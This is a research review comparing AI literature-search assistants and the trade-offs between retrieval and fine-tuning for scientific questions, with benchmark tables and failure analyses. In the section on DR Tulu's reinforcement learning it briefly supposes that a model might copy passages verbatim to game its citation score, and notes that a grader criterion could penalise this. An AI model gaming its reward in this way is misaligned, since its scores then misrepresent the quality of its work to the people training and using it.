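The three trained parts of OpenScholar needed very different kinds of data. The encoder, with 110 million parameters, learned from raw text that nobody had to label. The team started from Contriever, an existing open encoder trained to give similar vectors to excerpts from the same document and dissimilar vectors to excerpts from different ones. They continued this training on papers, news and mathematical text for 500,000 steps of 4,096 examples, or about 2 billion examples counting repeats.

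The team trained the reranker, which has 340 million parameters, on passages graded by Llama 3 70B. Llama wrote questions based on paper abstracts, then graded ten retrieved passages per question from 1 to 5. The team used passages graded 4 or 5 as good examples and those graded 1 or 2 as bad ones, and discarded the rest.

To make the 8B writer, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for two passes on 130,135 examples, half scientific and half general. Many of the scientific examples came from OpenScholar itself. A language model wrote literature questions based on 10,000 recent papers, and Llama 3.1 70B answered them using the full pipeline. The training data included the drafts, comments and revisions as well as the final answers, so the small model could learn each step.

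The team also had the larger model compare each first draft with the final answer. It chose the first draft about 20% of the time, because repeated editing had made some answers worse or more repetitive. The team added the chosen version to the training set only if it also scored at least 4.5 out of 5 for both organisation and accuracy.

### What each part contributed

Asai and colleagues removed one part at a time and repeated the test on the 100 computer-science questions.

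| Part removed | 8B: correctness | 8B: citations | GPT-4o: correctness | GPT-4o: citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Training of the writer | 49.4 | 42.3 | – | – |
| Reranking | 49.6 | 28.2 | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| Self-criticism | 51.1 | 50.2 | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| Citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 30.6 |

Reranking made the biggest difference. Without it, the citation score fell by 20 points for the 8B version and 17 for the GPT-4o version, probably because the model writing the answers had fewer passages to support its claims. Training that model raised the citation score by almost 6 points and correctness by about 2, though the gain in correctness could be chance with so few questions.

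Self-criticism helped GPT-4o but not the 8B model. This may be because the 8B model was trained on answers already revised through self-criticism, so its first attempt was already close to a revised answer. If so, a laboratory could skip self-criticism with the smaller model to save time.

Training also helped the small model use more passages. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B did best with about 10 passages and got worse with more, although hundreds would fit in its prompt. The trained version still performed well with 20.

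### PaperQA2 and SciRAG

Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues presented PaperQA2 in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), shortly before OpenScholar appeared. PaperQA2 is an agent that searches the literature, reviews what it has found and searches again if necessary. GPT-4o reranks the passages, summarises them and writes the answer.

In Asai and colleagues' tests on the 108 questions, PaperQA2 beat the human experts on one narrow measure, the share of citations that supported their sentence. Its share was 53%, compared with 44% for the experts and 43% for OpenScholar 8B. But its answers averaged only 167 words and covered much less of the literature, citing about three papers, while the experts cited six and OpenScholar 8B about 22. The comparison may underrate PaperQA2, because the OpenScholar team had to run it without access to paywalled papers. PaperQA2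 cost between $0.30 and $2.30 per question, compared with about $0.003 for OpenScholar 8B.

Later systems have changed how the search works. *SciRAG* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenScholar's library but adds the citation links between papers. It first outlines the answer, then looks for relevant passages. If those aren't enough, it follows citations one step, to the papers that a source cites and the papers that cite it. A language model labels parts of each abstract as theory, method, experiment or application, and links papers into chains, such as a theory in one paper that supports an experiment in another. SciRAG then writes its answer from the papers in the strongest chains.

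Using GPT-4o without further training, SciRAG scored 69.0 for correctness and 34.0 for citations on the computer-science questions. OpenScholar with GPT-4o scored 57.7 and 39.5. SciRAG therefore seems to cover more of the expected points but support them less well. The OpenScholar scores are identical to those in the preprint, so Ding and colleagues probably reused them, and any change in the marking model could have affected the gap. SciRAG also removes links that it classifies as contradictory. This makes the answer more coherent but could hide a real disagreement in the literature.

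### Dedicated tools against general-purpose models with search

The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, used without retrieval, is no longer a useful baseline because scientists can now use general-purpose models that search the web many times before they answer. In tests with models from 2025, dedicated literature tools were still better at finding papers and writing well-cited reports, but results on other questions were mixed.

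*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these systems on a newer version of OpenScholar's 100 computer-science questions. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tested its own 8B model and several general-purpose ones on the same questions. Scores from the two papers seem comparable, since OpenAI Deep Research, a general-purpose research agent, scored 79.4 in one and 79.6 in the other.

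| System | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu 8B | Dedicated to research reports | 88.3 |
| Asta Scholar QA (best version) | Dedicated to literature | 87.9 |
| Elicit | Dedicated to literature | 85.5 |
| SciSpace Deep Review | Dedicated to literature | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 agent with Ai2's paper search | General-purpose | 79.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | General-purpose | 79.4 |
| GPT-5 with web search | General-purpose | 74.8 |
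| Gemini 3 Pro with web search | General-purpose | 69.8 |
| OpenScholar 8B | Dedicated to literature | 58.0 |

The best dedicated tools scored 5 to 18 points higher than the general-purpose systems. Bragg and colleagues attribute the high scores of Asta, Elicit and SciSpace to their citations, so the answers may have differed less in content. OpenScholar 8B came last in the table, more than 20 points behind the GPT-5 agent. Ai2's current assistant is Asta, and according to the institute's *Now in Nature* (2026), OpenScholar laid the groundwork for Asta's report writer.

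The way a system searches can matter as much as the model. GPT-5 scored 79.8 with Ai2's paper search, 74.8 with web search and 61.1 with the search tools that Shao and colleagues built for DR Tulu. Asta Scholar QA scored between 86 and 88 whether it used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 or the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Dedicated tools had a clearer advantage in finding papers. On 267 difficult computer science searches, Asta Paper Finder scored 39.7 and the GPT-5 agent scored 26.4. Both searched Ai2's collection of papers, and Paper Finder used two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, so its advantage must come from the search procedure. Its score still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

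#### How a small model reached the top

DR Tulu, an 8B model, reached this level after two stages of training. Its starting model, Qwen3-8B, scored 57.2 with search tools. Shao and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 16,000 worked examples in which GPT-5 searched for information and wrote an answer, which raised the score to 72.3. They then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 more questions, which took about 27,000 GPU-hours and raised the score to 88.3.

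Long research answers don't have a single correct version that a program can check, so another language model graded each answer against a list of criteria:

S = Σₖ wₖJₖ / Σ(positive wₖ)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, which is negative for undesirable features, and Jₖ is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how well the answer fits the criterion. During training, a language model also compared several of DR Tulu's answers to the same question and wrote new criteria that separated the good answers from the bad. For instance, if DR Tulu started copying passages word for word to improve its citation score, a new criterion could penalise that.

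DR Tulu costs about 0.2 cents per question to run, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI Deep Research. But its lead is specific to this test. GPT-5 with web search scored higher on the other three sets of questions. Over all four sets, including health and general research, GPT-5 averaged 65.8 and DR Tulu averaged 65.6.

Some of the dedicated tools may also fit the computer-science test unusually well. Ai2 runs the test, makes Asta and helped to build DR Tulu. DR Tulu's training included questions from OpenScholar's users and rewarded good citations, which the test also measures.

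#### Is the gap closing?

General-purpose agents were catching up quickly in 2025. With the same search tools, OpenAI's o3 scored 66.4 on the computer-science questions and its successor GPT-5 scored 79.8, which cut the gap to the best version of Asta from about 21 points to 8. On 75 multiple-choice questions about biology papers, the GPT-5 agent scored 82.7% and Falcon, a dedicated agent from FutureHouse, scored 74.7%, though chance could explain the difference. Bragg and colleagues suggest that custom-built procedures may become less valuable if new models keep doing best in simple, general-purpose agents. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since these tests, so the lead in the table may already have shrunk or disappeared.

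*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, November 2026) tested five general-purpose tools running newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro), but no dedicated search tool. The tools searched for the 102 articles that researchers had found for a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. None of the articles they named was invented, a big improvement on closed-book GPT-4o.

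Access to journals made a large difference. With a university library login, OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. OpenScholar's library contains only open-access papers, so in a field where many articles are behind paywalls, a general-purpose agent with a login may find more than a dedicated tool like OpenScholar.

Al Kalbani and colleagues then gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers only from documents the user uploads. When they asked for a supporting quotation from each article, Codex and Claude Code copied every quotation exactly, while NotebookLM changed the wording in 7 of 101. In a longer synthesis, NotebookLM also took a sentence from a referee's comment on an article's manuscript and attributed it to the article. Restricting a model to the supplied documents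 therefore doesn't guarantee accurate quotation.

Two experts rated the three syntheses on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written them. The lead author of the original review gave Claude Code 4.3, NotebookLM 3.7 and Codex 3.3, while an independent storm researcher gave all three between 2.8 and 2.9. Both rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. The instructions may partly explain this, because they prohibited unsupported claims but did little to encourage the tools to interpret the evidence.

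## How large a library does retrieval need, and where does it fail?

Retrieval has no minimum library size comparable to the billions of tokens that continued pretraining needs, because a single document can be enough to answer a factual question.

Answering a question about the state of a field takes many more documents. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI systems on cuprates, a family of copper-based superconductors. One question was what evidence there is that cuprates have a quantum critical point, where a material changes phase at absolute zero. The experts expected ten lines of evidence, and the best answers gave only a few of them. In *LitTraceQA* (2026), a test of finding evidence in scientific papers, 65% of the 4,978 questions take at least two papers to answer.

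### The odds of finding everything

Suppose a library contains a share c of the passages a question needs, and the search finds a share s of those. The chance of getting any one passage is cs. If the passages are independent of one another, the chance of getting all n is

(cs)ⁿ

| Chance of getting each passage | All of 3 | All of 5 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
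| 73% | 39% | 21% | 4% |

The lower two rows are realistic. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), keyword search found 90% of the relevant documents in a library of only 1,144, and vector search found 73%. Gaps in the library also lower the chance of finding a relevant passage. If the library holds 80% of the relevant papers and the search finds 90% of those, the chance of finding each passage is 72%.

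Real searches often find or miss similar passages together, so the chance of finding every relevant passage is usually higher than the table suggests. An answer based on nine of ten passages can still be useful, unless the tenth contradicts the others.

### What happens as a library grows

MassiveDS, a library of 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four fifths of them general web text, was the first of its size that researchers tested on answering questions. They had used earlier trillion-token libraries only to test how well a model predicts text. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) reports how Llama 2 7B performed when given passages from random samples of MassiveDS. Accuracy on trivia questions kept rising as the samples grew, from 64.1% without retrieval to 77.0% with the full library. Accuracy on medical exam questions,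 which need more reasoning, rose only from 36.6% to 39.4%.

A library much smaller than MassiveDS worked about as well when its source matched the task. On questions whose answers came from Wikipedia, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia gave the same score as all of MassiveDS, 34.6%. On the text of scientific papers, a library of arXiv papers alone lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 7.18 to 6.64, and all of MassiveDS lowered it to 6.57.

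Adding documents can also stop helping. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) enlarged a library in twelve steps of about 22 million web pages each. On one set of search-engine questions, the first step let the models answer 16–21% of the questions they had got wrong without retrieval. The second step added only 3–4%, and after about the fourth, the gains were hard to distinguish from chance. Larger libraries helped because the retrieved passages contained the answer more often; the models did not get better at using the passages.

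This early plateau probably depends on how often the web repeats an answer. If m pages contain a fact and the library is a random fraction f of all pages, the chance that it includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

A random twelfth of the pages has an 82% chance of including a fact that appears on 20 pages, but only an 8% chance of including one that appears on a single page. A large random sample of other documents therefore does little to help retrieve a result that appears in only one paper. A laboratory does better to collect its own field's papers as completely as it can.

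#### More documents, worse answers

Extra documents can also make results worse, because they compete with the relevant ones for the few places in the prompt. Wang and colleagues measured this by keeping 500 questions and their relevant documents fixed while adding other documents from the same invented company. They tested vector search, BM25 (a keyword method that gives most weight to words that are rare in the library), and an agent that explored the files without a search index. Scores are out of 100.

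| Documents in the library | Keyword search | Vector search | Agent exploring files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

All three methods got much worse as the library grew, although it still contained every answer. The agent was at least as good as keyword search up to about 10 million tokens, or roughly a thousand papers of 10,000 tokens each. But even in the smallest library, it used 39 times as many tokens per question. A laboratory with a few hundred papers could let an agent read the files directly if it can afford the extra tokens.

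The documents were synthetic e-mails, tickets and wiki pages, with outdated near-copies of the right ones added on purpose, so the drop may be smaller for research papers. The vector search also used a small encoder and supplied only five passages. But *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) reports a similar problem with vector search, with Qwen3 32B's accuracy falling from 10.4% to 7.1% after the library grew from about 100,000 documents to 9.8 million. Keyword search found relevant documents more reliably in the larger library, perhaps because the added pages gave it better estimates of which words are rare. However, those pages came from the general web, and papers from the same field are probably harder for a keyword search to rule out because they share the question's vocabulary.

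### Small and curated, or large and open?

Filtering can make a library both smaller and better. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built CompactDS from many of the same sources as MassiveDS, but cut the web text from 894 billion words to 172 billion. The smaller library needed only 4% of the memory and gave a slightly higher average score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test.

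With CompactDS, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.1% on a set of exam-style tests, compared with 51.3% with Google Search and 48.3% without retrieval. The researchers removed web passages that overlapped with the test questions, and filtered Google's results more strictly, which may account for part of CompactDS's lead over Google Search. No single source did as well as the full library. Academic papers alone gave 49.4%, and the best single source, mathematical text, gave 51.6%. Because these tests cover many subjects, the results are weak evidence of how varied a library for one field should be.

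Guo and colleagues tested a library of 1,726 experimental papers from one field. To build it, they took the references from 15 review articles, added 28 recent papers, and used a language model to pick out the experimental work. Twelve experts wrote 67 questions, and panel members graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

NotebookLM, answering only from the curated papers, did better than four assistants with web search on completeness, balance and supporting evidence. The web-based systems often cited popular articles and unreviewed preprints. However, NotebookLM also had a prompt written for physicists that asked for competing views, so the library may not explain all of its advantage. A system the team built used the same papers but did worse than NotebookLM on text. The answers date from December 2024, and web search has improved a great deal since.

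More recent results suggest that a very large library can work well if the search suits the field. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a tool for Europe PMC, a search engine with more than 40 million life-science records. A language model turns each question into up to seven keyword queries, which can specify a gene, disease or chemical. It then picks out the relevant sentences from the papers. On 91 detailed questions about biology papers, GPT-5.4 answered 17.6% correctly without retrieval, 70.3% with web search and 78.9% with this tool. The tool's lead over web search is about eight questions, so it could be chance. The test also favoured the tool, because the developers kept only questions whose source paper Europe PMC held in full.

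Curation takes continuing work. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union from about 670 expert-written articles. The experts wrote them between 2011 and 2013 and nobody has updated them, so the articles often lack the information needed to answer questions about current events.

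### A library from the wrong field

A poorly matched library can be worse than none. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (Kelber, Jobst and colleagues, April 2026) describes an assistant for small models that uses "task-aware retrieval", in which a classifier first sorts requests by type. For general questions, the assistant searches 165,000 open papers, mostly in physics and computer science. For summaries and simplifications, it uses the full text of the paper concerned, and for facts about authors or publications, such as an author's affiliation, it queries a database.

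The team then tested the models on biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Text supplied | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | A model fine-tuned with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right abstract | 62.4 | 75.6 | 68.0 |
| None | 64.4 | 64.8 | 58.1 |
| Passages from the physics and computer-science library | 49.1 | 45.9 | 58.0 |

The unsuitable library lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 19 points. The fine-tuned model scored the same with the irrelevant passages as with none, probably because it had learned to ignore them, but without documents it scored lower than the untuned models. The scores in the top row appear to come from a different set of questions, so the other two rows can be compared more reliably with each other.

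Even on questions that suited the library better, retrieval lowered answer scores, though it improved citations. On OpenScholar's 108 questions that require several papers, adding retrieval reduced the scores from language-model judges from 4.19 to 3.72 out of 5 for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 4.32 to 4.04 for the larger Llama. Kelber and colleagues suspect that small models struggle with long prompts full of passages. Neither model produced any verifiable citations without retrieval, but with it their citation scores were 18 and 25 out of 100, compared with 43 for OpenScholar 8B.

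Fine-tuning raised the 3B model's answer scores to as high as 4.00, close to those of the 8B model with retrieval. The study does not compare the assistant with and without the task classifier, so it is unclear how much task awareness contributed. The clearer lesson for a laboratory is to let the system answer without documents when the search finds nothing relevant.

### Where retrieval fails

#### Missed passages

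A search can miss a paper that uses different words from the question. In the cuprate study, systems with the curated library overlooked papers that provided important evidence for a quantum critical point but never used the term. A specialist would have known that the experiments were connected.

Search methods differ in what they miss. *A Domain-Aware Pipeline for Structured Extraction and Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) compared them on 100 questions about superconductors. Keyword search was best for looking up a material's critical temperature from its formula, vector search helped with open questions, and a combination of the two helped with comparisons across papers. In biology, a search can also miss papers because of synonyms, since a paper may refer to the gene TP53 or to its protein, p53. Running several differently worded searches reduces this risk.

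#### Distracting passages

Retrieval can find a useful passage and still fail if less useful ones take its place in the prompt. To estimate how much this lowers accuracy, Lyu and colleagues retrieved 100 passages per question and chose the three that most increased the model's probability of giving the correct answer. On three of the tests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.0% without retrieval, 63.0% with the best ordinary selection and 71.2% with this ideal selection. No real system can choose this way, because it requires knowing the answer, but the result suggests that better selection could add as much accuracy as the library did.

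#### Outdated and contradictory papers

A library that covers a field's history also contains its abandoned ideas. Some systems, when asked about cuprates with added electrons, cited early evidence for one form of electron pairing but did not mention the later work that had revised it, even though that work was in the curated library.

Labelling passages with their dates and any corrections can help models choose the right version. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of European law and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. When each passage carried its date and a label marking the correction, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and the four larger models were almost always right. Scientific disagreements are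 harder because the newer paper isn't always correct, but a retrieval system can at least attach the publication date to every passage.

#### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers with serious errors or fraud, but copies remain in many libraries. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of open papers used in both MassiveDS and CompactDS, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of these papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. An AI model did nearly all of the study's reading and checking, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops related tools, so an independent count would be useful.

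Models can't make up for missing retraction notices from memory. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models misclassified 82–88% of the articles as not retracted.

Literature assistants have had the same problem. In 2025, MIT Technology Review asked several of them questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without a warning. After Consensus added better retraction data, it cited only five of them. This failure is unusually easy to reduce, because public databases already list most retractions. The research catalogue OpenAlex had flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers that Gracia looked up.

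#### Null results that nobody published

Retrieval cannot find an experiment that was never written up. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study of social-science experiments in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. Suppose researchers run 100 experiments that find an effect and 100 that don't, and publish 60% of the first and 20% of the second. A complete library of the published papers would then contain three positive results for every null one.

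Even published null results can be hard to find, because authors often leave them out of the title and abstract. If an assistant finds no failed attempts at an experiment, that is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried it. Chauhan argues that AI systems for research could make the bias against null results about twice as strong, but that estimate is based on assumed multipliers, not measurements of a working system.

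#### Paywalled text

Guo and colleagues had to get 961 of their 1,726 papers from publishers because only the rest were freely available on arXiv. A library limited to free copies would have lacked more than half of the experimental record.

Many services have only the abstract of a paywalled paper. Europe PMC holds about 41 million abstracts from PubMed but only 12 million full texts. An abstract may show that a paper is relevant, but it usually leaves out details such as exact experimental conditions. This is why library logins, which give access to full texts, helped the coding agents in the Spanish plume test.

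#### Figures and tables lost in conversion

Software that converts papers to plain text often drops or scrambles everything except the paragraphs. Kelber and colleagues removed tables and figures from their library, and the Europe PMC tool ignores figures and supplementary files. In *LitTraceQA*, tables make up 16% of the pieces of evidence its questions rely on, figures 13%, and equations or algorithms 13%. A paper's text may repeat some of this content, but a library without tables and figures could still lack evidence for many questions.

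Keeping the images solves only part of the problem. Guo and colleagues' own system stored figures and retrieved them mainly by their captions. When asked about the size of vortices, tiny whirlpools of current in a superconductor, it did not find the image the experts wanted, whose scale bar shows a vortex about 100 ångströms across. Even when the system retrieved a suitable figure, it could not read values from the plot and relied on the paper's written description of it.

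## On the same questions, does training or retrieval help more?

Retrieval has usually helped more than training on raw text, and much more when the questions were about facts the model had never seen. Training has matched or beaten retrieval in some studies that added rewritten text or practice questions to the training data. However, few of these comparisons are fair.

In a fair contest, both methods start from the same model, use the same documents and answer the same questions, at a similar cost in computing and human effort. The trained model also shouldn't get practice with the test's format that the other model lacks. The best design tests four versions: the starting model and the trained model, each with and without retrieval. If S₀ is the starting model's closed-book score, S_T and S_R are the scores with training or retrieval alone, and S_TR is the score with both, then

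overlap = (S_T − S₀) + (S_R − S₀) − (S_TR − S₀)

The overlap is large when the two methods supply much the same information, and near zero when each adds something the other doesn't.

### The fusion study

In October 2026, Radha and colleagues, from Los Alamos National Laboratory and NVIDIA, published results for both training and retrieval on their 250 expert questions about laser fusion. The comparison is only partly fair because they trained one model and gave retrieval to two others.

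#### How the scoring worked

Each model answered every question three times. Three language models (GPT-5.4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Nemotron Ultra) then graded each answer without knowing which model had written it, and the median of their grades was the answer's score. On numerical questions, the right value was worth 55% of the marks, the method 20%, the units 15%, and the assumptions and uncertainty 10%.

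If at least two of the three judges found a critical physics error, such as a wrong equation or inconsistent units, the answer could score no more than 40%, even if its final number was right. An answer that would otherwise have earned 90% lost 50 points, so a model's average could rise quickly once it made fewer such errors. Radha and colleagues attribute most of the improvement from training to fewer physics errors, and Gemma 4 also made fewer with retrieval.

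Any two judges agreed on whether an answer contained a critical error in 82–88% of cases, so the score on a single question is rough. The researchers also checked 30 of the judgements and agreed with all of them. Two of the judges, GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra, also graded their own answers. That could affect the ranking of models, but it matters less when the same judges compare a model before and after a change.

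#### The results

The team trained the specialist, Prospero, from Nemotron 49B on about 17 billion tokens of text and a million worked examples. For retrieval, the team used two research agents, URSA and Open Deep Research, to gather evidence from the literature. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Closed-book, no added training | With training | With retrieval (URSA / Open Deep Research) |
|---|---|---|---|
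| Nemotron 49B | about 30 | about 40 | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | Not tested | 48.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | Not tested | 63.9 / 64.5 |

Training raised Nemotron's score by 10.7 points, and retrieval raised Gemma's by about 14. The difference between the two retrieval agents' scores was well within the margin of error, although Open Deep Research used about 3.4 times as many tokens as the other agent.

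GPT-5.4's gain from retrieval was too small to distinguish from chance. The model could probably already recall most of the relevant facts. It scored lowest, 55, on numerical calculations, and retrieving a paper doesn't perform the calculation. Judges found critical errors in 58–71% of the numerical answers, depending on the model.

A scientist who could use any of these models would have gained most by choosing a stronger one. GPT-5.4 without retrieval scored about 14 points higher than Gemma with retrieval and 23 points higher than Prospero.

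#### What the training changed

Prospero did better than its starting model, Nemotron, on 169 questions, the same on 28 and worse on 53. One of the questions it improved on asks for the ratio of the electrical force to the gravitational force between two protons 10 micrometres apart. Nemotron's answer was wrong by a factor of about 10¹¹. Both forces fall with the square of the distance, so Prospero cancelled the distance out and got the right ratio.

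One of the questions it got worse at concerns a spherical shell that speeds up as its outer layer burns off, much like a rocket. The right formula is

u = u_ex ln(M₀/M)

where u is the shell's speed, u_ex the exhaust speed, M₀ the initial mass and M the remaining mass. Nemotron derived this in two of three attempts. Prospero lost the logarithm every time.

The proton question needs no knowledge of fusion, and the scores by topic suggest that much of Prospero's gain didn't depend on such knowledge either. It gained 24.8 points on plasma equations and 23.7 on transport properties, such as heat conduction, though these groups had only 14 and 11 questions. It gained less than average on the two topics closest to fusion itself, with 7.4 points on fusion concepts and 6.4 on ignition and confinement. About 83% of the worked examples came from general mathematics and science, and Prospero also improved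 by nearly 16% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Some of the 10.7 points therefore probably came from better problem-solving rather than from the fusion literature.

#### Two missing experiments

Radha and colleagues did not try retrieval on Nemotron 49B, the model they trained, or on Prospero. Gemma may simply have been better at using documents than Nemotron would have been. The methods also used different material, since the training text was a fixed set of 1.3 million documents and the agents ran their own searches. The results show that each method can help a fairly weak model, but not which would have helped Nemotron more.

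The team also didn't test the two stages of training separately. A version of Nemotron trained only on the worked examples would show what the 17 billion tokens of papers added. Radha and colleagues doubt that training on papers is worth the cost when a model already knows the field. They advise measuring what a general-purpose model already knows, and how much retrieval adds, before paying for training.

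### A medical model and its general-purpose counterpart

A medical study from May comes closer to the four-way design. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested models on writing the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The models saw only the title in the closed-book test and also received abstracts of earlier studies in the open-book tests.

The team compared Google's general-purpose Gemma 27B with MedGemma 27B, its medical version. Three language models scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one.

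| Abstracts supplied | Gemma | MedGemma | MedGemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Five per search query | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Ten per search query | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |
| All the right ones | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |

Supplying the right abstracts raised Gemma's score by 0.81, about twice the 0.40 that medical training added. Together they added 0.95, which is 0.26 less than the sum of their separate gains. About two thirds of the benefit of medical training therefore disappeared once both models had the abstracts.

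MedGemma's closed-book lead was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but its lead with the right abstracts narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Human ratings of a sample of 20 meta-analyses showed similar leads, 0.43 closed-book and 0.15 with the abstracts, but the sample was too small for either to be significant. Ha and colleagues conclude that supplying sources largely cancels the advantage of medical training. That seems right when the sources are complete. But MedGemma kept a lead of 0.31 with five abstracts per query, so specialist training may still be useful when the search is imperfect.

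The design favours retrieval. The team kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions a language model judged possible to infer from the abstracts, and then supplied exactly those abstracts, while MedGemma's training covered medicine in general. But retrieval still helped more than medical training in the more realistic test, where software had to find the relevant abstracts among 25,000. Gemma gained 0.54 to 0.60 in that test.

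Neither model was good at spotting bad evidence. When the researchers reversed the claims in the abstracts, both models wrote conclusions based on the false claims. Gemma scored 0.98 and MedGemma 1.00, far below their closed-book scores.

### Questions about new events

News that appeared after a model's original training makes a useful test because the answers can't have been in the original training data. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) used Wikipedia pages about events in the United States from August to November 2023, both as training text and as the library for retrieval. GPT-4 wrote 910 questions from these pages, and the researchers checked the questions.

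In early 2026, Yang, Song and colleagues ran a similar test in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, using more than 10,000 questions about events in 2024 that each require the model to combine several facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Mistral-7B, which both teams tested.

| Version of Mistral-7B | 2023 events | 2024 events, several facts |
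|---|---|---|
| Starting model, closed-book | 48.1 | 27.6 |
| Trained on the original text | 50.4 | 32.0 |
| Trained on the text and ten paraphrases | 58.8 | – |
| Trained on practice questions | – | 81.3 |
| Starting model, with retrieval | 87.5 | 65.4 |
| Trained on the text and ten paraphrases, with retrieval | 83.0 | – |

In the 2023 test, retrieval added 39 points, training on the original text added 2, and training on ten paraphrases added about 11. This is one of the fairer comparisons because the model, documents and questions were the same. But ten paraphrases are very few by current standards. *Synthetic Mixed Training* used far more synthetic text per document and found that training beat retrieval in five of six cases. The 2023 result is therefore good evidence against training on a few versions of a text, but it is little evidence about the methods available now.

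The gap was also smaller for established knowledge. On astronomy questions from MMLU, Mistral scored 62.5% on its own, 65.1% after training on relevant Wikipedia pages, 67.8% with retrieval and 69.7% with both. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that further training on familiar subjects partly refreshes what a model has already seen.

#### Why practice questions won

In the 2024 test, training on practice questions beat retrieval by 16 points, but the conditions favoured training. Yang and colleagues trained Mistral on questions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote from short extracts, then tested it on questions that GPT-4 wrote from the same extracts. Many test questions may therefore have closely matched practice questions.

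The trained model also had a new output layer for choosing among the options, while the model with retrieval had only three worked examples in its prompt. Part of the trained model's lead could therefore come from being better at the test format. Training a second model on the same practice questions, with the retrieved passages included, would have made the comparison fairer.

The comparison also put training on raw text at a disadvantage, because it used a small LoRA adapter on two of the weight matrices in each attention layer, which leaves little room for new facts. Results were similar on an older set of science questions that models may have seen before. In physics, Mistral scored 35% closed-book, 36% after training on raw text, 63% with retrieval and 81% after training on practice questions.

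#### Farming and 3D printing

Developers were already using both fine-tuning and retrieval widely when these comparisons began. In January 2024, de Luis Balaguer, Benara and colleagues set up both for agriculture in *RAG vs Fine-tuning*, and noted that the pros and cons of each method were not yet well understood.

The most lopsided result comes from *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing* (Sagor, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), which used about 600 papers, standards, guidelines and data sheets on 3D printing both as a library for retrieval and as training text for Llama 3 8B. Four experts compared the answers to 200 questions. They judged the answers with retrieval more accurate than the starting model's in 75.5% of cases, but the trained model's answers more accurate in only 5.6%.

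This is poor evidence against training in general. Sagor and colleagues trained the model on raw text without question-answer pairs, so the training didn't teach it to use that text to answer questions. The experts found only 32% of its answers understandable, which suggests that it had trouble answering at all. Such severe damage is also surprising, because the team used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is so low that an adapter should change the model only slightly. A problem with the set-up may have contributed.

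### Training a model to use what it finds

Training can make a model worse at answering with retrieval. In the 2023 news test, Mistral with retrieval did worse after training on the paraphrases than before it. A model trained only to answer without retrieved passages may make less use of them when they are in its prompt. Several methods therefore include retrieved passages in the training examples.

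#### RAFT

*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used training recipe. Each training example contains a question, several documents, and an answer that includes the reasoning behind it and a quotation from the relevant passage. In a share P of the examples, one document contains the answer and the rest are distractors, which don't help answer the question. In the remaining 1 − P, all the documents are distractors, so the model has to learn the answer rather than find it in the documents.

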